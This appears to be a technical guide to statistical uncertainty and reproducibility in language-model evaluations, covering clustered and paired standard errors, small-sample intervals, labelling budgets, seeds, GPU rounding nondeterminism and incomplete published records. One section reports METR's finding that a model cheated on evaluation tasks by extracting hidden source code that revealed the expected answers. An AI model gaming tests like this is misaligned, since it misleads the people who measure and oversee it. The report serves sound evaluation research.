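A tester can calculate the clustered standard error without knowing the correlation. For each group, she subtracts the overall average from each mark, adds up the results and squares the total. She then adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column gives the ratio of the two standard errors as an equivalent number of independent questions.

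| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, ignoring groups | Clustered standard error | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions on each text) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (several questions on each text) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,800 |
| MGSM (each question in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP gives less information than RACE-H even though it has nearly three times as many questions, so a record that lists only the number of questions would be misleading.

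*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrased questions similarly, by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

### Comparing two models

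If two models answer different items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. If they answer the same items, the tester can get a smaller standard error by calculating it from the differences on each item. Some prompts tend to produce harmful answers from any model, and pairing the results removes that shared variation.

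Suppose the invented tester sends her 400 prompts to a second model, and the judge flags 68 of its answers, or 17%. On 48 prompts it flags both models, on 40 only the first, and on 20 only the second. With *b* and *c* for the last two counts, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 5 points, and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(60 − 1) / 400 = 1.9 points

The paired interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so chance in the prompts and answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval from −0.5 to 10.5, which would not rule out chance. A reader who has only the two rates has to use the unpaired formula. The paired formula requires the item-level marks, or at least the counts of 48, 40 and 20. Neither interval accounts for the judge's errors.

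Repeats are much more useful in a paired comparison. In the earlier example of a 100-item benchmark, a second model might solve the two kinds of item 85% and 25% of the time, five percentage points worse than the first model on every item. The table gives the standard error of the difference between the models, in percentage points.

| | One answer per item | Ten answers per item |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7.0 | 4.6 |
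| Paired | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Pairing removes the variation in item difficulty, and repeats reduce most of the remaining variation. Only the two together reliably detect a gap of five points. The gain is usually smaller with real models, because they don't differ by the same amount on every item.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in real models' scores. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test if their scores are unpaired. Pairing the scores by question or averaging many answers to each question reduces this to 8 points when done alone, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions did. Wang used only tests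 with correct answers, so harm rates may behave differently.

For readers without item-level data, Wang also offers a rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score when each item has one answer. The invented example fits this well (1.9 against 2.1 points).

To plan a comparison, a tester can work backwards from the smallest difference she wants to detect. Miller gives the number of items as

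*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference to detect, *ω*² is the variance between items in the models' true differences, and the *σ*² terms are each model's within-item variance. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the comparison above, the expression in the second bracket is about 0.15, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 460 prompts and detecting 3 points about 1,300.

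In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. He seems to have made a mistake in using 1/9 for *ω*², because his stated assumptions, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the correlation between models is 0.5, give 1/12. That would reduce the number to 727. His general advice still holds, since many benchmarks are much smaller than either figure.

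Comparing several models increases the chance of a false positive. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, each pair would still have a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.9. The invented gap of 5 points is 2.6 standard errors, so it would be significant as the only comparison but not as one of 15. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyses all the language models together in one statistical model, which gives the same answers as Miller's formulas when there are only two. The paper applies this method to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, and concludes that ranking claims need both pairing and an allowance for the number of comparisons.

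### A fixed benchmark or the items it stands for

Most of these formulas treat the items as a sample from a larger population. Sometimes only the items themselves matter, as when a second laboratory tries to reproduce a published score. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, call accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy. They call accuracy on all similar items generalized accuracy. The estimate is typically much the same for both, but the uncertainty is not. For benchmark accuracy, the between-item variance drops out of the formula, because the items would be the same next time. The 100-item example gives these standard errors:

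| Answers per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points |

One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without being clearly better at that kind of task. A tester who reports "60%, standard error 1.2 points" has to say whether she means accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks or on that kind of task in general. Wang criticises the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, because they cover only variation between runs, while most readers want to know about ability beyond those tasks.

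Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model solves an item follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model's ability − item's difficulty

The tester treats the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell-shaped distribution. The tester estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties together, then calculates the expected accuracy on new items from the same distribution.

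NIST's *New Report* summarizes tests of 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite. It compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals, followed by averaging the repeats for each item, and a simple average over the questions gave the widest. The mixed model's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. For example, a benchmark where every item is either fairly easy or fairly hard would violate the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution. Testers can check for such problems, and a record of a mixed-model result should include the assumptions and the checks.

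A tester can also use the fitted model to decide whether to add more items or more repeats. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one asking questions about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeats should therefore help more on the argument task, and new questions should help more on the table task.

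All of this assumes that a wider population exists and that the items resemble a random sample from it, but few benchmarks are built that way. If one person wrote the hypothetical tester's 400 prompts, her interval describes other prompts that this person might have written. Real users may ask for quite different things, and a larger *n* would not correct for that.

### Small samples and extreme scores

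The usual interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the average score as following a bell curve. Wang considers this safe above about 100 items, which is generally true for scores in the middle of the range. For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of items. If a model gives 2 harmful answers to 400 prompts, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 1.2%, which includes impossible negative harm rates.

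Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. It always stays between 0 and 100%.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 88 of 400 | 18% to 26% | 18% to 26% |
| 2 of 400 | −0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

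In the last row, the usual method gives an interval of zero width. A reader who has the counts can replace it with Wilson's interval in a minute. Both methods require independent items.

The normal approximation is also unreliable for paired comparisons when the models rarely differ. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on five prompts where the other does not, and the reverse never happens. The normal approximation gives a *p*-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally harmful) of about 0.025, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The exact *p*-value is the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06, which is slightly above the threshold.

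### When there are no harmful answers

A tester who finds no harmful answers can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives approximately

*θ* = 3 / *n*

If none of the answers to 400 prompts are harmful, the upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers is 0.75%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be less than 5%. This "rule of three" also gives the 2.9% limit for the judge that made no errors on 102 pairs of identical answers.

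A harmful-answer rate of 0.75% would be far too high for a widely used model, since it means 7,500 harmful answers per million requests. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would give no harmful answers in a 400-prompt test 96% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers.

Those trials have to be independent. Asking 100 prompts 300 times each would show that harm is rare on those prompts, but would be weak evidence about untried prompts. The limit also assumes that the tester would notice any harmful answer. If people check only the answers a judge flags, and the judge catches 85% of harmful ones, the limit for 400 prompts rises to 3/(0.85 × 400) = 0.9%.

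### How many people should label each item

A tester who can afford 1,000 human labels could get one person's label on each of 1,000 items, or ten people's labels on each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied this choice with simulations based on five sets of human labels. The labels covered toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and two questions about job-related tweets.

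For each item, the simulation drew a split of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and sampled *K* human labels from it. Model A's *K* answers came from the same split. Model B's *K* answers came from that split mixed with random noise, which made it slightly worse by design. The aim was to find the smallest total number of human labels at which a significance test could detect that A was better. The table gives the results with 30% noise for two ways of scoring the models, one comparing the most common label for each item and the other comparing the whole split of labels.

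| Data | Most common label: total labels (people per item) | Whole split: total labels (people per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, second question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough and that adding people per item is often better than adding items. The second conclusion depends heavily on the scoring method. For accuracy against the most common label, which is how most benchmarks work, one or two people per item was best in four of the five cases. A large panel also makes the noisy model's most common answer more reliable, which narrows the gap between that model and the better one.

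The figures in the last column shouldn't be used as a guide for designing a test either. With 120 people per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight items, and with 240 people per item, 250 labels cover only one. Such small numbers of items can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisy on every item. A real model might fail only on medical questions, and a test with eight items could miss that. Pandita and colleagues say that they did not try other kinds of noise or check their results with newly collected labels.

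*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also favours many labels per item, up to 100. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. These findings may be compatible, because two ratings are too few to show how opinion is split on an item, so a second rating adds less than a rating of a new item would.

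Labels are also clustered when the same person marks many items, because a strict annotator is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by resampling real labels. In the toxicity data, the same people had marked all 20 comments in a batch. 500 labels seemed enough to separate two models on accuracy when the researchers ignored this grouping, but the number rose to 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

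The invented tester needs one verdict per answer, so it makes sense for her to have one or two people label each answer and to cover as many answers as her budget allows, with some overlap between annotators to measure agreement. To learn how divided people are about an answer, she would need many more people to label it. In either case, the record should include the number of different annotators. Only three people labelled her validation answers, so her figures reflect the judgement of just those three, however many answers they read.

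### Runs left out of the count

The last number to record is how many runs the tester excluded, along with the reason. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published an example in June. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

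METR reported the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs. The choice of rule can matter more than the sampling error, since the interval for the first rule does not include the estimate for the second. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement and says its tasks can't give reliable values as high as 270 hours.

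Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh for some of them. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Dropping them assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the similar runs that remain. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate of this size, which is why the interval is so wide.

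A total count of excluded runs would not reveal that last problem, so the record should list exclusions by item. It should also state the exclusion rule, how the tester detected the cases, and whether she chose the rule before seeing the scores. If a different reasonable rule would change the conclusion, she should report both results, as METR did.

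## Seeds and randomness between runs

If the tester in the invented example sent her 400 prompts again, the judge might flag 81 or 97 answers instead of 88. She could try to remove this variation by setting a seed, or repeat the test to measure it. Measuring it is more useful to someone interpreting a harm rate, and it is the only option with many hosted models.

### What a seed fixes

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below 0.60. The drawn numbers look random, but they come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. With the same seed, probabilities and software, the model writes the same answer.

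An evaluation can use random numbers in several places, and each may have its own seed.

| Where chance enters | What the seed fixes | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Which prompts the tester takes from a larger set | A hash of the chosen prompts; the seed is a useful extra |
| Order of examples and options | Which worked examples come first; which answer is option A | The seed, or the prompts exactly as sent |
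| The tested model's output | Which tokens the model writes | The seed of each run, or a note that there was none |
| The judge's output | The judge's reasoning and verdict | The judge's own seed, or a note that there was none |
| Resampling for intervals | Which items enter each bootstrap sample | The number of resamples; the seed is optional |
| Training | The starting weights and the order of the training data | The weights of a trained judge; the seeds if the claim is about a training method |

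A seed alone does not reliably identify the items, because the same seed selects different prompts if someone reorders the dataset. The bootstrap seed matters least, since changing it only shifts the ends of the interval slightly.

The tested model and the judge need separate entries because testers often want different amounts of randomness from them. In the psychosis study, Reese and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for the tested models, to imitate the chat apps, and to 0 for the judges, so that they would apply the criteria consistently.

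Researchers learned how training seeds affect results from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average results looked as if they came from different algorithms. Researchers therefore need several training seeds to support a claim about a training method, but not one about a single finished model, whose weights no longer change.

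In some evaluations, "seed" means a starting instruction or topic rather than a random number. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, starts from "seed instructions", short descriptions of a situation to explore, such as a user who wants help hiding a safety fault. An auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the tested model. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected "seed" topics from clinicians and patients and had language models generate more. Seed instructions are items, so a record should list or hash them with the other items. The auditor can improvise different conversations from the same instruction, so the record should also give the number of conversations per instruction.

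### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the model always writes the most probable token and uses no random numbers, so the seed should have no effect. Reruns still often differ because of rounding.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

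The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU may divide up its sums differently for a batch of 8 than for a batch of 32. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains that other users' requests can therefore change a user's answer, even though no information passes between the requests.

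A GPU normally does its calculations in a fixed order for a given batch, but a user of a hosted model has no control over the batch. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got exactly the same result each time. This contradicts a common explanation for differences between runs, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order.

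These tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model predicts every later token from different text, so a long chain of reasoning can end with a different answer. A seed doesn't prevent this when the temperature is above zero either, because a small shift in the probabilities can make the same random number select a different token.

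Long answers contain more near-ties. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how close the two leading tokens were at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the positions were so close that the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the next. A simplified version of their calculation gives the chance that two GPUs write different answers of *L* tokens:

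chance of a difference = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*, with *q* = ½ × *ρ* × *s*

Here *q* is the chance that one token changes, *s* is the typical shift in the gap between the two leading tokens' log-probabilities, and *ρ* measures how common near-ties are. The half is there because only a shift towards the second token can change the choice. Cooper and colleagues found *ρ* between 0.06 and 0.17. The typical shift was 0.063 in BF16 and, for one pair of GPUs, 0.000018 when the model calculated in FP32. The lowest *ρ* gives these chances:

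| Length of answer | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 17% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 tokens | 85% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 tokens | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

Cooper and colleagues report similar measurements. They ran three models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, and between 31% and 100% of problems got different answer text on at least one pair of GPU types. Changing the seed on a single GPU, which should have no effect at temperature zero, changed the output in 6% to 25% of comparisons for ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute this seed effect to changes in the batches.

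Different outputs can get the same score. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a factual test would have marked them the same at that point.

An unnoticed change of prompt can look like rounding noise. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 model normally inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues' runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different answers on GPUs whose answers would otherwise have matched. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date to solve this. In a published record, a hash of the complete prompt, including everything the template adds, would reveal the same problem.

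### The cost of an identical rerun

Testers who run the model themselves can remove most of this variation. Using FP32 throughout is the simplest remedy, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores most weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it, answers differed between configurations on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

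Thinking Machines Lab instead made the order of the additions independent of the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving open models, built a deterministic mode on this work.

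Different kinds of GPU can produce different results even with a fixed order of operations for each batch size, because they may do the arithmetic differently. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement code that uses the same operations in the same order on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Only one of their twelve combinations showed any difference, on a single problem, and its final answer was the same on every GPU. Their code ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

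An identical rerun is very helpful for finding a bug or checking that a second laboratory has set up the test correctly, because any difference then has a cause that someone can look for. But it does not make the harm rate more accurate. In the speed test, the improved remedy took about 60% more time, and a tester who only wants a better estimate should spend that time on more prompts or more repeats.

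### How much scores vary between runs

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
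|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which helps explain their larger spread on AIME'24. Cooper and colleagues summarize the standard deviation of 9.2 points as a variation of up to 9%, which understates the spread, since the best and worst of the 12 scores would typically be about 30 points apart. Tossing a coin for each of the 30 problems would give almost the same standard deviation, √(0.25/30) = 9.1 points. The same model's spread on MATH500 is much smaller, partly because each problem there is worth 0.2 points instead of 3.3.

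Yuan and colleagues also tested the models at temperature 0.7, averaging 16 or 64 runs of AIME'24 in each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation of these averages was 0.6 to 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.2 to 0.9 with 64. If the runs were independent, averaging 16 of them should divide the standard deviation by 4 and averaging 64 should divide it by 8, so single runs of the two reasoning models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 7 points.

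They conclude that testers using BF16 may need substantially more runs for the same statistical confidence, but this is doubtful. One model's average was exactly the same in all six FP32 configurations, which suggests that every configuration used the same seeds. Repeating the same random draws can make FP32 averages agree closely without bringing them closer to the model's true accuracy. Rounding in BF16 hardly changes the probabilities, so a run that diverges is about as informative as a run with a new seed. They also recommend using several runs at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars, which is still good advice.

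Variation between runs can also make progress look larger than it is. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andreas Hochlehnert and others, which found that many reported improvements in reasoning came partly from unfair comparisons and unreported variance.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs per task. It reports that the same agent often gets different outcomes on the same task, and that consistency and other aspects of reliability have improved much less than accuracy. It recommends that testers report the variance on each task as well as the average score.

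The variance on each task can distinguish agents with the same average score. In an invented example, agent X always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while agent Y has a 70% chance of solving each one. Both average 70%, but X's score never changes, while Y's has a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task five times in a row is 70% for X and only 17% for Y. A developer can also look for whatever X's 30 failures have in common, whereas Y fails on different tasks each time.

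The total score can hide such changes, as in the rerun of a judge on Arena-Hard described earlier.

### Reporting the best run

Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and a developer runs the test five times and publishes the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score is on average about 2.3 points too high. The overstatement grows with the number of runs and with the spread.

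| Runs made | Average overstatement, spread of 2 points | Average overstatement, spread of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 13.1 |

Reporting the best of five runs is especially misleading if the developer runs a rival's model only once. If the two models are equally good, each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, so the developer's model has a five in six chance of beating the rival's.

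A tester can select a run for its good score without meaning to. She might suspect a bug after a disappointing score, run the test again and stop when the result looks reasonable. To avoid this, she should decide the number of runs in advance and report them all. She can exclude a run that really was faulty, but the record should say so. If she used several seeds to choose between prompts or versions of a model, she needs new runs for the final score.

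The best score from five complete runs is different from pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts at an item succeeds. In the earlier 100-item example, where the model solves half the items 90% of the time and the other half 30%, average accuracy is 60% and pass@5 is 92%. Pass@5 is a legitimate measure if users can make five attempts and recognise a correct answer, but a reader who mistook it for ordinary accuracy would greatly overrate the model.

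### One seed, several seeds or unseeded repeats

| What the tester reports | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One run with a fixed seed | Others can try to regenerate the same answers | How much the score would change with another seed |
| Five runs with stated seeds | An average and a rough spread; others can try to regenerate each run | The exact size of the spread |
| Fifty runs without seeds | A precise average and spread for these items | How to regenerate any particular answer |

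If five runs with the same seed give identical scores, the software gives repeatable results. The runs don't show what scores other seeds would produce, so the tester must not report the result as a standard deviation of zero.

Choosing seeds in an obvious way, such as 1 to 5, helps because a reader who sees seeds 3, 17 and 41 may wonder whether the tester ran others and left them out. A single conventional seed such as 42 is still weak evidence against selection, since the tester could have tried others first.

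Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.9 to 4.3 points. Publishing all five scores takes little space and lets readers calculate their own statistics.

For most readers, many unseeded repeats are better evidence than one seeded run. Their main drawback is that the answers can't be regenerated, but the tester can largely make up for this by saving the answers for others to grade again. Repeats don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

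### What hosted services offer

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic outputs" to users who keep the seed and all other settings the same. Replies also include a system fingerprint, a code for the servers' configuration. According to OpenAI, that configuration may change a few times a year, and there is a small chance that answers will differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, calls the seed a preview feature and promises only a best effort. It warns that answers are generally less deterministic when the user allows longer ones, which is consistent with the calculation above.

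OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. The thread is weak evidence of the company's plans, so testers should check the interface they use.

Some models no longer let users control temperature either. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same settings as removed from that model.

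The effect of sending a temperature setting to a model that doesn't support it depends on the provider. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting. On Amazon Bedrock, the request can fail, as users of the code editor Cursor found in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. A tester who requested temperature 0 through OpenRouter could therefore record "temperature 0" even though the setting was never applied. The record should list the settings the service accepts as well as those requested.

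Seeds are mostly useless for regenerating a hosted model's exact answers when the model's probabilities change from run to run. One reply in the OpenAI forum thread calls them "quite pointless" in that case. The tester still controls the seeds that choose the items, shuffle the options and draw the bootstrap samples, because those steps run on her own computer. She can also report how many times she repeated the run and how far the scores differed, which is what readers most need to know about chance. If the service accepts no seed, "not available" is a complete and honest entry, whereas a blank could also mean that she forgot to set a seed or didn't write it down.

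### The entry for seeds and repeats

Suppose the hypothetical tester repeats her test four times, making five runs in total. In these invented results, the judge flags 88, 81, 97, 84 and 90 answers, an average of 88 per run, or 22%. She also has the judge mark the first run's answers four more times to see how much of the variation comes from the judge.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice and order of items | All 400 prompts, each sent separately; no random choice |
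| Model's answers | Temperature 1.0, accepted by the API; seed not available; no system fingerprint |
| Judge's verdicts | Temperature 0, accepted by the API; seed not available |
| Runs | Five planned, five completed, five reported |
| Harmful verdicts in each run | 88, 81, 97, 84, 90 |
| Average and spread | 22.0%; standard deviation between runs 1.5 points |
| Repeated marking of the first run's answers | 88, 87, 88, 89, 88 harmful verdicts |
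| Standard error of the average | 0.7 points for these 400 prompts; 1.6 points for similar prompts |
| Resampling | None |

The judge's repeats differ by only one or two answers, so most of the variation between runs comes from the tested model. If she had published only her lowest run, she would have reported a harm rate of 20%.

A tester who runs an open model herself should also report the seed of each run, the type and number of GPUs, the batch size, the number format, the software versions and whether she used a deterministic mode. Without those details, someone who reruns the evaluation with the same seed and gets a different score can't tell whether a mistake or rounding caused the difference.

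## Reproducibility and the state of published records

Explaining a failed rerun is only one reason to publish provenance metadata. The wider case has four steps:

1. A score depends on the instrument (the items, harness, settings, judge and counts) as well as on the model.
2. A change of instrument can move a score by as much as the differences that people report between models.
3. Nobody can work out the instrument from the score alone.
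4. Without a record of the instrument, a reader therefore can't confidently compare a score with one from another source, or rerun the test.

### How well the argument holds

Scores depend on how they are measured, as LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores show, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In Zhang's tests, rewording the judge's prompt moved one model's harm rate by up to 20 points but barely changed another's. Effects like these could explain the difference between harm rates of 17% and 22%, though probably not between 5% and 60%.

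A large gap between published scores is weaker evidence of instrument effects when the scores may come from different models. Reuel and colleagues found two MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues also found that GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations, and the name "GPT-5" is less ambiguous.

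Readers usually can't infer the evaluation setup from a score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. After an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi learned that the reports had used different scaffolds and that the official scaffold's version label had since changed, but they still couldn't decide which score to cite. A score sometimes gives a clue to the sample size, but a win rate of 0.143, for example, fits both 4 wins out of 28 and 1 out of 7.

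The argument applies mainly to reruns and to comparisons between sources. Its conclusion is too strong for comparisons within a single report. If one tester runs two models on the same undocumented test, the gap between their scores is still informative, provided the judge makes similar errors on both.

Keeping records costs much less than rerunning scores that testers doubt. Batzner and colleagues estimated that rerunning the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their collection would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model and no judge, and about $370,000 with an expensive model and a judge. They assumed only 20 tokens of output per item in both cases, so the real cost would be far higher for agents and for models that reason at length.

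### The Evaluation Cards audit

The largest audit of published records comes from Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards project. In June 2026 the project had about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of the results came from Every Eval Ever, so they over-represent English-language benchmarks and the largest models. They include 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

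The required fields for each combination were the temperature and the maximum reply length. Agent benchmarks also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. At least one required field was missing from 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits.

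This minimal set leaves out seeds, hardware, the judge and the number of items, so someone might be unable to rerun even the 3.5% that passed. In other cases the test is too strict, because some harnesses score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, which requires neither setting, and some recent models don't accept a temperature. The 96.5% is good evidence that records are incomplete, but it doesn't measure the share of results that nobody could reproduce.

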